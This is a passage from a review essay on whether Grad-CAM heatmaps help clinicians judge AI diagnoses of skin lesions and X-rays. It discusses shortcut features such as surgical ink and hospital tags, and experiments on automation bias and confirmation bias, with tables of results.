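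A viewer could also look at a heatmap without guessing why the network used that region. *Artificial intelligence research in radiation oncology*, a guide for clinicians, recommends using heatmaps only as a sanity check on location. A dermatologist who followed that advice would conclude only that the network had used the lower left of the lesion. The critics' argument is therefore about how people use heatmaps in practice, and it depends heavily on the psychological claim that viewers prefer a sensible reason.

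Research outside dermatology gives that claim some support. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024) reviews a project in which physicians helped to design an AI tool for chest X-rays. The physicians tried to understand the system's results only when these were relevant to their own hypothesis or to the diagnoses they were considering. This finding concerns their attention and doesn't show that they misread anything. Experiments that measure diagnoses with and without heatmaps are a better test.

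Chanda and colleagues write that when the highlighted region contains nothing a dermatologist would recognise as a sign of disease, the user is left clueless about the basis of the decision. But the user has still learned something, since a highlight on bare skin is a reason to distrust the score. A heatmap is most likely to mislead when the area it highlights happens to contain a good reason for the diagnosis.

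### Two networks with the same heatmap

Chanda and colleagues' hardest case is a region that contains both a genuine sign and something merely correlated with the diagnosis, such as a ruler or a surgical mark. The man's lesion is such a case, with the veil and the ink side by side. Simple arithmetic shows that Grad-CAM can produce the same map for a network that uses the veil and for one that uses the ink.

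Let each network have a single feature map of two by two cells, with the veil and the ink both inside the lower left cell. In the veil network, the map responds to blue-white veils. In the ink network, it responds to purple ink. For this photograph, both have the values

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y = 0.5\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij} - 1.25$$

The raw score $y$ is 2.75 in both cases, which corresponds to the 94% in the original example. The gradient is 0.5 for every cell, so the weight is 0.5, and both heatmaps have a 4 in the lower left and zeros elsewhere. Both maps are accurate, because all of each network's evidence came from that cell.

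The networks give different results on other photographs. If someone removes the ink, the veil network stays at 94%, while the ink network's score drops to −1.25, or 22%. If a nurse marks a harmless nevus with the same ink, the ink network gives 94% and the veil network 22%.

The example depends on a coarse grid. A real veil usually spreads over several cells and a line of ink is thin, so a finer map might separate them. Chanda and colleagues also note that the common artefacts are almost always in the skin around a lesion and rarely inside it. They rely on this when they test their own system with heatmaps, although they consider heatmaps insufficient for clinicians. They compare the average Grad-CAM value inside the lesion with the average outside. The ratio of inside to outside was 35.9 for their system and 4.1 for an ordinary network. They conclude that the ordinary network had learned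 false associations more often. A ratio of this kind can't establish that, but the lower value is a reasonable warning sign.

A finer heatmap can't show which of two properties a network used if both belong to the same pixels. For example, if a camera gives its photographs a blue cast, and a clinic uses that camera mainly for suspicious lesions, a network might learn the cast instead of the blue-white veil seen in some melanomas. Pixels that show the veil would also have the cast.

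An accurate map can give the dermatologist some information about what the score rests on. Suppose that before seeing it she thinks there is a 60% chance that the score rests on the veil, 20% that it rests on the ink, and 20% that it rests on the dark corners of the photograph. The map marks only the lower left, where the veil and the ink both are, which rules out the corners. That leaves 75% for the veil and 25% for the ink. The veil is still three times as likely as the ink, because the map doesn't distinguish between them. She has good grounds to be somewhat more confident in the veil, though she would be wrong to treat the 75% as certainty. "Reassures without informing" is therefore too strong, and Rudin herself allows that heatmaps can help show which parts of an image a classifier doesn't use.

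Critics expect people to make that mistake. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* summarises a 2021 article by Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding", meaning that users believe they understand the system better when they don't. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, similarly argues that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without making clinicians any better at telling correct output from incorrect.

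### Surgical ink in real photographs

The ink network is a hypothetical example, but a real network has made the same error. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. The markings were gentian violet, a dye surgeons use to draw on skin. According to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), the ink raised the network's melanoma scores for nevi (moles) and significantly lowered its specificity. In a clinic, that would mean more biopsies of harmless moles.

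A network can pick up this habit if doctors mark suspicious lesions more often than harmless ones, because the ink then helps predict the diagnosis in the training images. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept photographs with surgical markings in its data. The paper suggests that the markings were probably less of a problem there, because every lesion needed removal and none was benign, but it acknowledges a theoretical risk that doctors had outlined the more suspicious-looking melanomas.

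Rulers raise the same concern. Physician's Weekly describes a study of Moleanalyzer-pro, a market-approved network trained on more than 150,000 images. Researchers digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to photographs of 130 lesions. The lesions stayed the same, so any change in the diagnosis had to come from the scale bar.

If a network relies on surgical staples, a heatmap that marks them is correct and useful. Yet *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* criticizes heatmaps for being prone to highlighting staples, skin markings and pen annotations. The review argues more convincingly that heatmaps rarely separate what drives a prediction from what merely accompanies it.

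### Can a heatmap expose a shortcut that nobody suspects?

Surgical ink is now a familiar problem, and a dermatologist who has read about it will look for it. A shortcut she has never thought of is harder to detect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem through an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She has not been told that the network relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the images.

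They built networks with known flaws. In one experiment, they pasted a tag reading "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to sort hands by bone age. They classed a network as flawed if adding the tag to other X-rays made it put more than 85% of them in the pre-puberty group. They classed it as normal if no shortcut they tested had this effect on more than 10% of images. They did the same with a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the work on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

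They tested four heatmap methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. They compared each method's maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The scores below measure structural similarity, where 1 means the maps are identical.

| Method | Hands, flawed network | Hands, normal network | Knees, flawed network | Knees, normal network |
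|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The flawed networks' maps highlighted the tag, so someone who already suspected the tag and had tagged images could use them as evidence. But the normal networks' maps also resembled the ideal map, even though the tag barely affected those networks. For SmoothGrad on knee images, the two networks' maps differed by 0.01 in similarity to the ideal. With plain gradients on dog images, the normal network's maps were closer to the ideal (0.76) than the flawed network's (0.71). A bright patch over ink is therefore weak evidence that a network depends on the ink, at least with these methods.

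Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that the flawed and normal networks produced for such images and concluded that the methods gave no reliable warning. Their numbers are less clear-cut. For hands, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on their scale, so the maps did differ. But separately trained networks often produce different maps anyway, as Arun and colleagues found with chest X-rays. The engineer also has only one network and nothing to compare it with. And no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

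It was even harder to show that a network relied on the blurred background. The researchers had difficulty doing so with all four methods, even when they knew what to look for. Lighting and focus might pose the same problem in skin photographs, since neither has an outline that a heatmap could mark.

Adebayo and colleagues then gave the task to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model themselves. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had a warning about possible shortcuts. For the flawed classifier, the median rating was 4 among people who saw no explanation and 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had the warning. The heatmaps may have made people more hesitant, but they didn't lead them to reject the model. The only group to reject it, with a median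 rating of 2, had both the warning and TCAV scores, which measure a network's sensitivity to a named concept. TCAV can only test a concept that somebody has thought to define, so it doesn't solve the engineer's problem either.

The study's relevance to skin cancer is limited because none of the four methods was Grad-CAM and the participants were judging pictures of dogs. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes a more optimistic argument, that some post-hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. If explanations of flawed and sound networks differ measurably, a developer who can train both could use that difference. It is less clear how a dermatologist with one network and one patient could use it.

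### Complaints from clinicians

Clinicians also have practical objections. Chanda and colleagues consulted two board-certified dermatologists when designing their display. Both disliked the usual rainbow-coloured overlay because it hid the lesion. The dermatologists had to switch between the heatmap and the plain photograph to check whether a feature was there, which they found too tedious for diagnostic work.

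Chanda and colleagues replaced the overlay with a thin outline around the top fifth of the heatmap's values. The outline leaves the skin visible, but it hides how the values vary within the region, and its size depends on the chosen threshold. They also tried darkening the rest of the image slightly, but the dermatologists objected that this made the surrounding area harder to assess. For a real medical device, Chanda and colleagues suggest letting the user switch between heatmap and outline and adjust the opacity. This would probably solve the visibility problem, but it would not address the interpretability gap.

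Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* gave heatmaps the lowest average rating of the techniques compared, with especially low scores for usefulness to their goals. One wrote that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Others felt that the maps mostly highlighted the most obvious anatomical boundaries and showed too little of the transitional areas next to them, where cutting is most dangerous.

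*Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) compared five heatmap methods with the areas that two dermatologists considered relevant. Grad-CAM matched those areas best, and the dermatologists preferred it and its variant Grad-CAM++ to the others. This comparison doesn't show whether they would prefer a heatmap to a list of findings. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no concrete way to measure whether the methods highlighted the same features the experts were looking at.

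### Are heatmaps really "often rejected"?

Chanda and colleagues write that post-hoc methods are often rejected in medicine because of the risk of confirmation bias, citing both Rudin and Ghassemi and colleagues. This is a fair description of what critics recommend, but researchers who build skin cancer systems have mostly used post-hoc methods.

Chanda and colleagues report figures from a 2022 review of 29 studies of explainable AI on dermoscopic images. Only two studies used inherently interpretable methods. Of the other 27, seven used class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, five used Grad-CAM, and another seven showed the user similar images from a database. Allen and colleagues later found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer from 2019 to 2024. Seventeen used image-based explanations, and Grad-CAM was the most common technique, with seven papers. Eight papers used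 textual explanations based on concepts that dermatologists know.

These counts measure popularity among researchers. Post-hoc methods are popular because they need no expert annotations and are available in standard software libraries, while a concept-based system needs dermatologists to label hundreds or thousands of images. Using Grad-CAM does not imply endorsing it. The seven papers include Young and colleagues' critical study and Chanda and colleagues' system, which uses Grad-CAM only to outline findings.

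### What heatmaps are good for

Most defenders of heatmaps don't claim that they close the interpretability gap. Developers first used heatmaps for debugging, and the case for them is still strongest there. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes them as better suited to finding a model's wrong focus than to explaining its decisions. In its example, heatmaps showed that many networks for detecting covid-19 on chest X-rays used parts of the image outside the lungs, including the marker for a portable X-ray machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for sicker patients, so the marker helped predict a bad outcome without being a sign of disease.

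This is reasonably consistent with Adebayo and colleagues' results, despite the apparent conflict. A developer can see that a network for lung disease shouldn't be using the edge of the film without already suspecting a portable marker. Heatmaps can show that a network is looking in the wrong place if the images contain the artefact and it is well away from the disease. They help much less with ink that touches the lesion, and probably not at all with a blue cast over the whole photograph. False alarms also matter less in debugging, because a developer can test a suspicious patch directly.

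*Clinical deployment environments* would extend this role from developers to auditors and the organisations that run clinical AI. It agrees with critics that these methods can't settle whether a particular recommendation is correct, but says they can help organise the search for problems. Rudin is sceptical even of this. In her view, someone who uses an incomplete explanation to troubleshoot an opaque model has to troubleshoot the explanation as well.

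Heatmaps can also be used to locate a finding, although in the chest X-ray benchmark they did this less well than radiologists, particularly for small lesions. If a model has already labeled a lesion as having an atypical pigment network, showing roughly where to look may be enough for a dermatologist to check the finding.

### Validation in place of explanation

If clinicians can't use heatmaps to decide whether to believe a diagnosis, they need another reason to trust it. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough internal and external validation, which means testing the system on new cases from the source of the training images and on cases from elsewhere. If it performs well across many hospitals, clinicians have some reason to trust it, whatever parts of the image it relies on. Others make a similar argument by comparing AI to drugs, which doctors prescribe when trials show that they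 work, even if nobody fully understands how.

Chanda and colleagues agree that validation matters but argue that clinicians also need to understand a system if it is to improve their own diagnoses. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, since a system can have both. They also dispute the comparison with drugs, which doctors can prescribe without knowing how they work. They think AI is more like an X-ray machine, because it can become unreliable when the incoming data change. Only trained specialists may operate X-ray machines, because someone has to recognise when they go wrong.

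Cinà and colleagues also reply that trials are slow and expensive, and that their participants often differ from the patients whom doctors treat. An explanation that exposes a clinically implausible model could save the expense of testing it. After approval, clinicians who check the reasons for individual predictions might notice problems that a one-time evaluation missed. To reduce bias in how people read explanations, Cinà and colleagues recommend better training and interfaces. They argue that this bias is no reason to abandon explanations, just as the misuse of p-values by many researchers is no reason to abandon significance tests.

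These replies support explainable AI in general more than heatmaps. To check why a model made a particular prediction, a clinician needs reasons they can evaluate, and Cinà and colleagues concede that heatmaps of images don't supply them. It also isn't obvious that training viewers would help much, because in the case of the two networks the map contains no information that a better-trained viewer could extract.

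Validation can also miss a network's reliance on ink. If the test images come from a clinic where surgeons mark most melanomas and few nevi, a network that relies on ink will do well on the test. External validation exposes the problem only if the other hospitals have different marking habits, or if someone deliberately includes marked nevi. Winkler and colleagues exposed this weakness in an already approved network, but they used a test aimed specifically at ink, and researchers have to suspect ink before they design such a test.

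*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus, and no trend over time towards either side. Cinà and colleagues don't think explanation methods are mature enough for guidelines to require any of them. They suggest that guidelines permit these methods and require developers to justify the one they choose. A developer who chose heatmaps for skin lesions would then have to argue that knowing the highlighted region is enough for the task.

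## Do heatmaps mislead the clinicians who see them?

If heatmaps reassure clinicians without informing them, as critics claim, clinicians who see a heatmap should accept more wrong diagnoses than those who see the same diagnoses without one. Researchers have tested versions of this prediction with chest X-rays, mammograms, and photographs of birds and skin conditions. Wrong AI advice did a lot of harm in most of these experiments, but adding a heatmap usually changed the harm very little.

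### What an experiment has to record

Once an experimenter has recorded a clinician's first answer, that answer and the AI's can each be right or wrong, which gives four cells:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right at first | Nothing to correct | Automation bias, if she gives up her answer |
| Clinician wrong at first | A chance to correct the error | False confirmation, if she keeps her answer |

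Confirmation bias does the most damage when the heatmap supports an error the clinician has already made. But a clinician who keeps a wrong answer isn't necessarily biased, since most people would probably give the same answer if they looked at the same lesion twice without any advice. Evidence of bias would be that clinicians keep a wrong answer more often, or with more confidence, when the AI agrees with it. The number of possible diagnoses also matters. Two wrong answers always agree if the only choices are melanoma and nevus, but they can differ if the doctor can name any of several hundred diseases. When they differ, the AI's answer doesn't confirm the doctor's.

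Researchers can't tell the two biases apart from final answers alone. Suppose 100 dermatologists look at a melanoma that the system calls a nevus, and 70 of them have the right diagnosis before they see its answer. Without a heatmap, 50 finish with the right diagnosis, and with one, 40 do. The heatmap may have led ten more people to give up a right answer (automation bias), or it may have kept ten people from reconsidering a wrong one (confirmation bias).

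The comparison in this example also depends on a group that saw the same prediction without a heatmap. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* had no such group, because the same three radiologists assessed 912 CT images first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Some of the gain may have come from looking twice, and some from learning where the AI had detected a tumour, which a plain arrow could have shown.

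### False confirmation by AI advice

Rosbach and colleagues looked directly for false confirmation, but with AI advice rather than heatmaps. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Pathologists routinely make this estimate by eye and often disagree. After a two-week break, the participants repeated the task with an AI system's estimate to consult. In each round, they worked against a timer for half of the images.

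Because the answers were percentages rather than simply right or wrong, Rosbach and colleagues measured how close the AI's figure was to a participant's mistaken first estimate, and how closely the participant then followed the AI. Participants tended to follow the AI more closely when its figure was nearer their mistaken estimate, and this relationship was statistically significant. They also became more confident when the AI agreed with them. The timer made them rely on the AI more overall, but it weakened the link between agreement and reliance, which the researchers had not expected.

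Part of this pattern could arise without any bias. A pathologist who estimates 40% and repeats that figure two weeks later will be close to an AI that gives 42% and far from one that gives 70%. The experiment had no second round without advice, so it is hard to know how much of the effect comes from people repeating themselves. The rise in confidence is harder to explain this way.

Rosbach and colleagues also describe an experiment by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals judged the risk of recurring ear infections with help from an AI. Almost none of them revised a wrong judgement after the AI had confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. That proportion depends on how often the AI made the same mistakes as the clinicians, so it might not apply to another system. Still, the experiment suggests that clinicians rarely catch their errors when the AI agrees with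 them.

This is relevant to a dispute about second opinions that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe. Kempt and Nagel would accept an AI's second opinion unless it differs significantly from the first doctor's. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. Under Kempt and Nagel's policy, no second doctor would review a case of false confirmation. But the ear infection study and the tumour cell experiment both concern the advice itself, so neither shows what a heatmap would add.

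In experiments on mammograms, wrong AI advice made radiologists much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Simulated suggestions, presented as an AI's, gave the right category for the first ten mammograms, to earn the readers' trust, and the wrong one for 12 of the remaining 40. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another experiment, in which median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer. Eye tracking showed that radiologists looked at these cancers less often and for less time.

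### How lay people judge heatmaps

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited 950 online workers for *HIVE* to judge several kinds of visual explanation, with 50 people in each of 19 studies. Most of the images were photographs of birds. Participants saw no species names, so they had to rely on the explanation instead of what they already knew about birds.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its Grad-CAM map and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. They accepted 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, so their acceptance was weak evidence that a prediction was right. If half of the predictions were right, about 52% of the accepted ones would be. The gap was wider for everyday objects, where participants accepted 70.8% of right predictions and 55.2% of wrong ones. Participants' confidence had almost no correlation with how well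 the heatmap located the object.

Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which stretches the usual definition because the participants had no belief about the bird for the heatmap to confirm. It is closer to a general readiness to trust. The result also doesn't show that heatmaps caused the trust, because no participants judged the predictions without an explanation. Kim and colleagues didn't include such a group because, with the names hidden, its members would have had no basis for judging the predictions.

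In a second task, participants saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, one for each of four possible species, and picked the one they thought belonged to the right species. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's own prediction was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The heatmaps therefore helped people identify the species when the model had already done so, but not when they needed to correct the model.

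Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is far from real use and that an ideal study would recruit experts in the task.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. For each case, participants saw the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray of a patient with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. On two cases without AI, they were correct about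 73% of the time.

They then worked through six cases with AI predictions, three from reasonably accurate models and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps. For the biased models, these highlighted features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age and has nothing to do with pneumonia. The bias should have been easy to spot, because the highlighted areas were plainly outside the lungs.

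The table gives the change in accuracy from the unaided cases, in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased models | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two points of the loss the biased models caused, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse with heatmaps to 7.2 points better). Clinicians therefore can't count on heatmaps to warn them about a biased model, even when the map marks the wrong part of the body. But the result doesn't support the idea that the heatmaps misled anyone. The clinicians gave their unaided answers on different cases, so the experiment also can't show how many of them gave up a right answer and how many were already wrong.

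### Heatmaps, text or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's advice alone, with a Grad-CAM map, with a short written explanation, and with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants thought they were using four different AI systems, but the same network produced all the advice.

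Three experienced radiologists also rated how clinically correct each explanation was. This rating is separate from whether the advice was right, since the AI might wrongly suggest a collapsed part of the lung but support this with a sensible account of what the X-ray shows. The rating also doesn't measure faithfulness, because the radiologists compared the explanation with the patient's X-ray, not with how the network reached its advice.

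Accuracy across all cases did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. These differences suggest that any misleading effect came mainly from the text.

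Averages hide the difference between good and bad heatmaps, though. Kayser and colleagues call an explanation deceptive if it is largely correct but accompanies wrong advice, or largely incorrect but accompanies right advice. Deceptive heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and Kayser and colleagues conclude that readers would have done better with no explanation. When the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, heatmaps combined with text did best, with accuracy 6.3 points higher than with advice alone and 4.5 points higher than with heatmaps alone.

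This supports one of the critics' claims, that a heatmap on a region containing a believable reason can make a wrong diagnosis harder to reject. But poor explanations also helped participants notice that the AI was wrong. An AI developer can't ensure that wrong diagnoses always come with poor explanations, because that would require knowing in advance which diagnoses are wrong.

The participants did not find the heatmaps especially reassuring. On average, they ranked the system with heatmaps last, slightly behind the one with no explanation, and thought it was 17% less accurate than the system with text. The heatmaps did not encourage hasty answers either, since participants spent 39.6 seconds on an X-ray with a heatmap and 36.0 seconds on one without an explanation. The experiment did not record participants' answers before they saw the AI's output, so it can't show whether deceptive heatmaps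 reinforced errors they had already made or caused new ones.

### Boxes around the abnormality

In an experiment described in RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues gave 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some of the advice was explained with boxes around the supposed abnormality, and some with similar X-rays from earlier patients. Like a heatmap, a box shows where the AI found its evidence, but it has a sharp edge and doesn't show whether the evidence was stronger in some parts of the box than in others.

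| Explanation | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar X-rays | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The difference in the last column was not statistically significant. Physicians were wrong about three-quarters of the time when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. The boxes made them decide faster. Prinster and colleagues measured "simple trust", roughly how quickly a physician agreed or disagreed with the advice, and it was higher with boxes even when the advice was wrong.

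Nobody in the experiment saw the advice without an explanation, so we can't calculate from the result how much harm the boxes themselves did. The physicians looked at each X-ray before the advice appeared but gave their diagnosis only afterwards, so those who got it wrong may have already been wrong before they saw the advice.

Earlier experiments on chest X-rays also had mixed results. Kayser and colleagues cite one in which visual explanations improved the diagnoses of doctors who weren't specialists in the task, and another in which maps locating lung nodules made no difference to performance.

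### An experiment in which heatmaps helped

The best result for heatmaps comes from Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times: alone, with AI advice, and with both AI advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The sessions were at least a month apart, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category, to make them wrong but believable.

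In half of the altered cases, radiologists saw the advice before making a decision. They followed the wrong category in 36.1% of these cases without heatmaps and in 17.8% with them. In the other half, they gave their own reading first. They then dropped a correct reading in favour of the wrong advice in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and in 17.2% with them. This second measure is very close to the automation bias cell of the four-cell test, and the experiment also includes the necessary comparison, in which radiologists get the same advice without a heatmap.

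These results contradict the claim that heatmaps make people follow wrong advice more readily. The reduction was largest among the least experienced readers, whose rate of following wrong advice fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. But the effect of heatmaps may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the session with heatmaps came last, when the radiologists had already read every mammogram twice, and a month may not have been long enough to remove the benefit of those readings. Any distrust they developed in the second session could also have carried over to the third.

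The altered recommendations may also have been easier to spot than genuine errors. The researchers changed the category, but the heatmap probably still came from the network's original output, so a mismatch between the two could have revealed the change. When the network itself is wrong, the heatmap comes from the same wrong output, so clinicians wouldn't have this clue.

The size of the effect is also somewhat uncertain. The raw counts correspond to a 62% cut in the odds of following wrong advice, while the adjusted analysis gives 44%. Pesapane and colleagues had only six clinicians. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) class any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias, although they admit that their thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

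### Lay people and skin lesions

The largest of these experiments on skin images is reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* under a different title on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes the same main findings in the published article.

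The first part involved 623 members of the public without medical training. Each judged whether the lesions in 12 ordinary, non-dermoscopic photographs were melanomas or nevi. The researchers chose each participant's photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two, and balanced the set between lighter and darker skin.

Each participant saw one of four displays, chosen at random. One showed only the AI's prediction and confidence, and the others added a Grad-CAM map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images. Participants answered once with the AI and once without it. Some gave their own answer first, while others saw the AI's answer first.

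AI advice raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change for each display, in percentage points:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

An explanation that helps people judge the advice should increase the gain in accuracy when the AI is right and reduce the loss when it is wrong. None of the three explanations did this. Those that helped most when the advice was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as expected if they made people follow the AI more often. The task had only two possible diagnoses, so accuracy could fall only if people gave up more right answers than they gained. The losses are therefore evidence of automation bias.

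The Grad-CAM map made little difference, adding 0.9 points to the gain and 0.7 points to the loss compared with the prediction alone. Text added 6.5 points to the loss, and this difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for participants' backgrounds. GPT-4V is several generations old, so the figures for text may not apply to current language models, but the Grad-CAM result doesn't depend on the language model.

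Every display improved accuracy overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If the gain from correct advice and the loss from wrong advice stayed the same with a worse AI, the benefit of all four displays would disappear once the AI was wrong about 37% to 39% of the time. An explanation that makes people follow advice more often makes the result better or worse depending on how often the AI is right, but it doesn't make a poor AI safe to use.

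Xu and colleagues found that the text rarely described signs of disease that weren't there. More often, it cited criteria that the lesion only partly met. In one case, the AI misclassified a dysplastic nevus, a benign mole with an unusual appearance, as a melanoma. The text cited the mole's mismatched halves, colours and border, which people learn to look for in a melanoma, and a lay reader would have had trouble seeing why these signs weren't enough. With a heatmap of the same lesion, the reader would have had to find such reasons alone, which may be why heatmaps were less persuasive.

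### Primary care physicians

In the second part, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three diagnoses, using an autocomplete list of 445 diseases. Most of the cases showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. The AI's average accuracy was about 79%.

Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone produced the largest gain and text the smallest, but the difference was not significant. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed with any of the displays.

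Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them from wrong advice. Another possible explanation is that the physicians' accuracy was already low, so wrong advice could not reduce it much. Lay people were initially right about 70% of the time, so their accuracy could fall much further. Each physician saw two or three cases in which the AI was wrong. If those cases were as hard as the others, each physician would initially have got about 0.3 of them right on average, and always following the AI would have lowered accuracy on them by only 11.5 points.

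Accuracy is also a poor measure of harm in this situation. A physician who wrongly suspects psoriasis and switches to the AI's wrong diagnosis of atopic dermatitis has followed bad advice, but her accuracy stays at zero. Accuracy also stays at zero when the AI confirms a physician's wrong diagnosis. Nearly nine in ten first answers were wrong, so in most cases where the AI was wrong, the physician had already been wrong too, and a change in accuracy can't reveal either problem.

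Xu and colleagues tried to separate expertise from difficulty by giving the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This is better evidence that training helps, but part of the comparison uses a measure that doesn't clearly show reliance. Participants counted as deferential if they got some cases right when the AI was right and none when it was wrong. A physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would miss both cases in a pair 78% of the time, and so might count as deferential.

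The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were worse at the task without help. Among lay people, the deferential group's unaided accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Xu and colleagues see a danger that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. That may be true, but people who are worse at recognising melanoma are also more likely to miss both of the AI's errors even when they rely on their own judgement.

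The physicians' confidence is more relevant to the critics' argument. It rose significantly with Grad-CAM (by about 3 percentage points) and with text (by slightly more), but not with the bare prediction, even though the bare prediction improved accuracy the most. The explanations seem to have reassured the physicians without informing them, though the effect was small. But a significant rise with one display and a non-significant rise with another don't prove that the two displays differ, and the physicians may have had good reason to feel more confident, since the AI had improved their answers. With text, but not with the other explanations, their confidence also matched their accuracy better than it did without AI.

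### Seeing the AI's answer first

A clinic could reduce the risk of automation bias by making doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of this order. Participants in the AI-first groups answered while they could see the AI's advice, then reconsidered after it disappeared. Everyone therefore had two rounds, so the groups put in similar effort.

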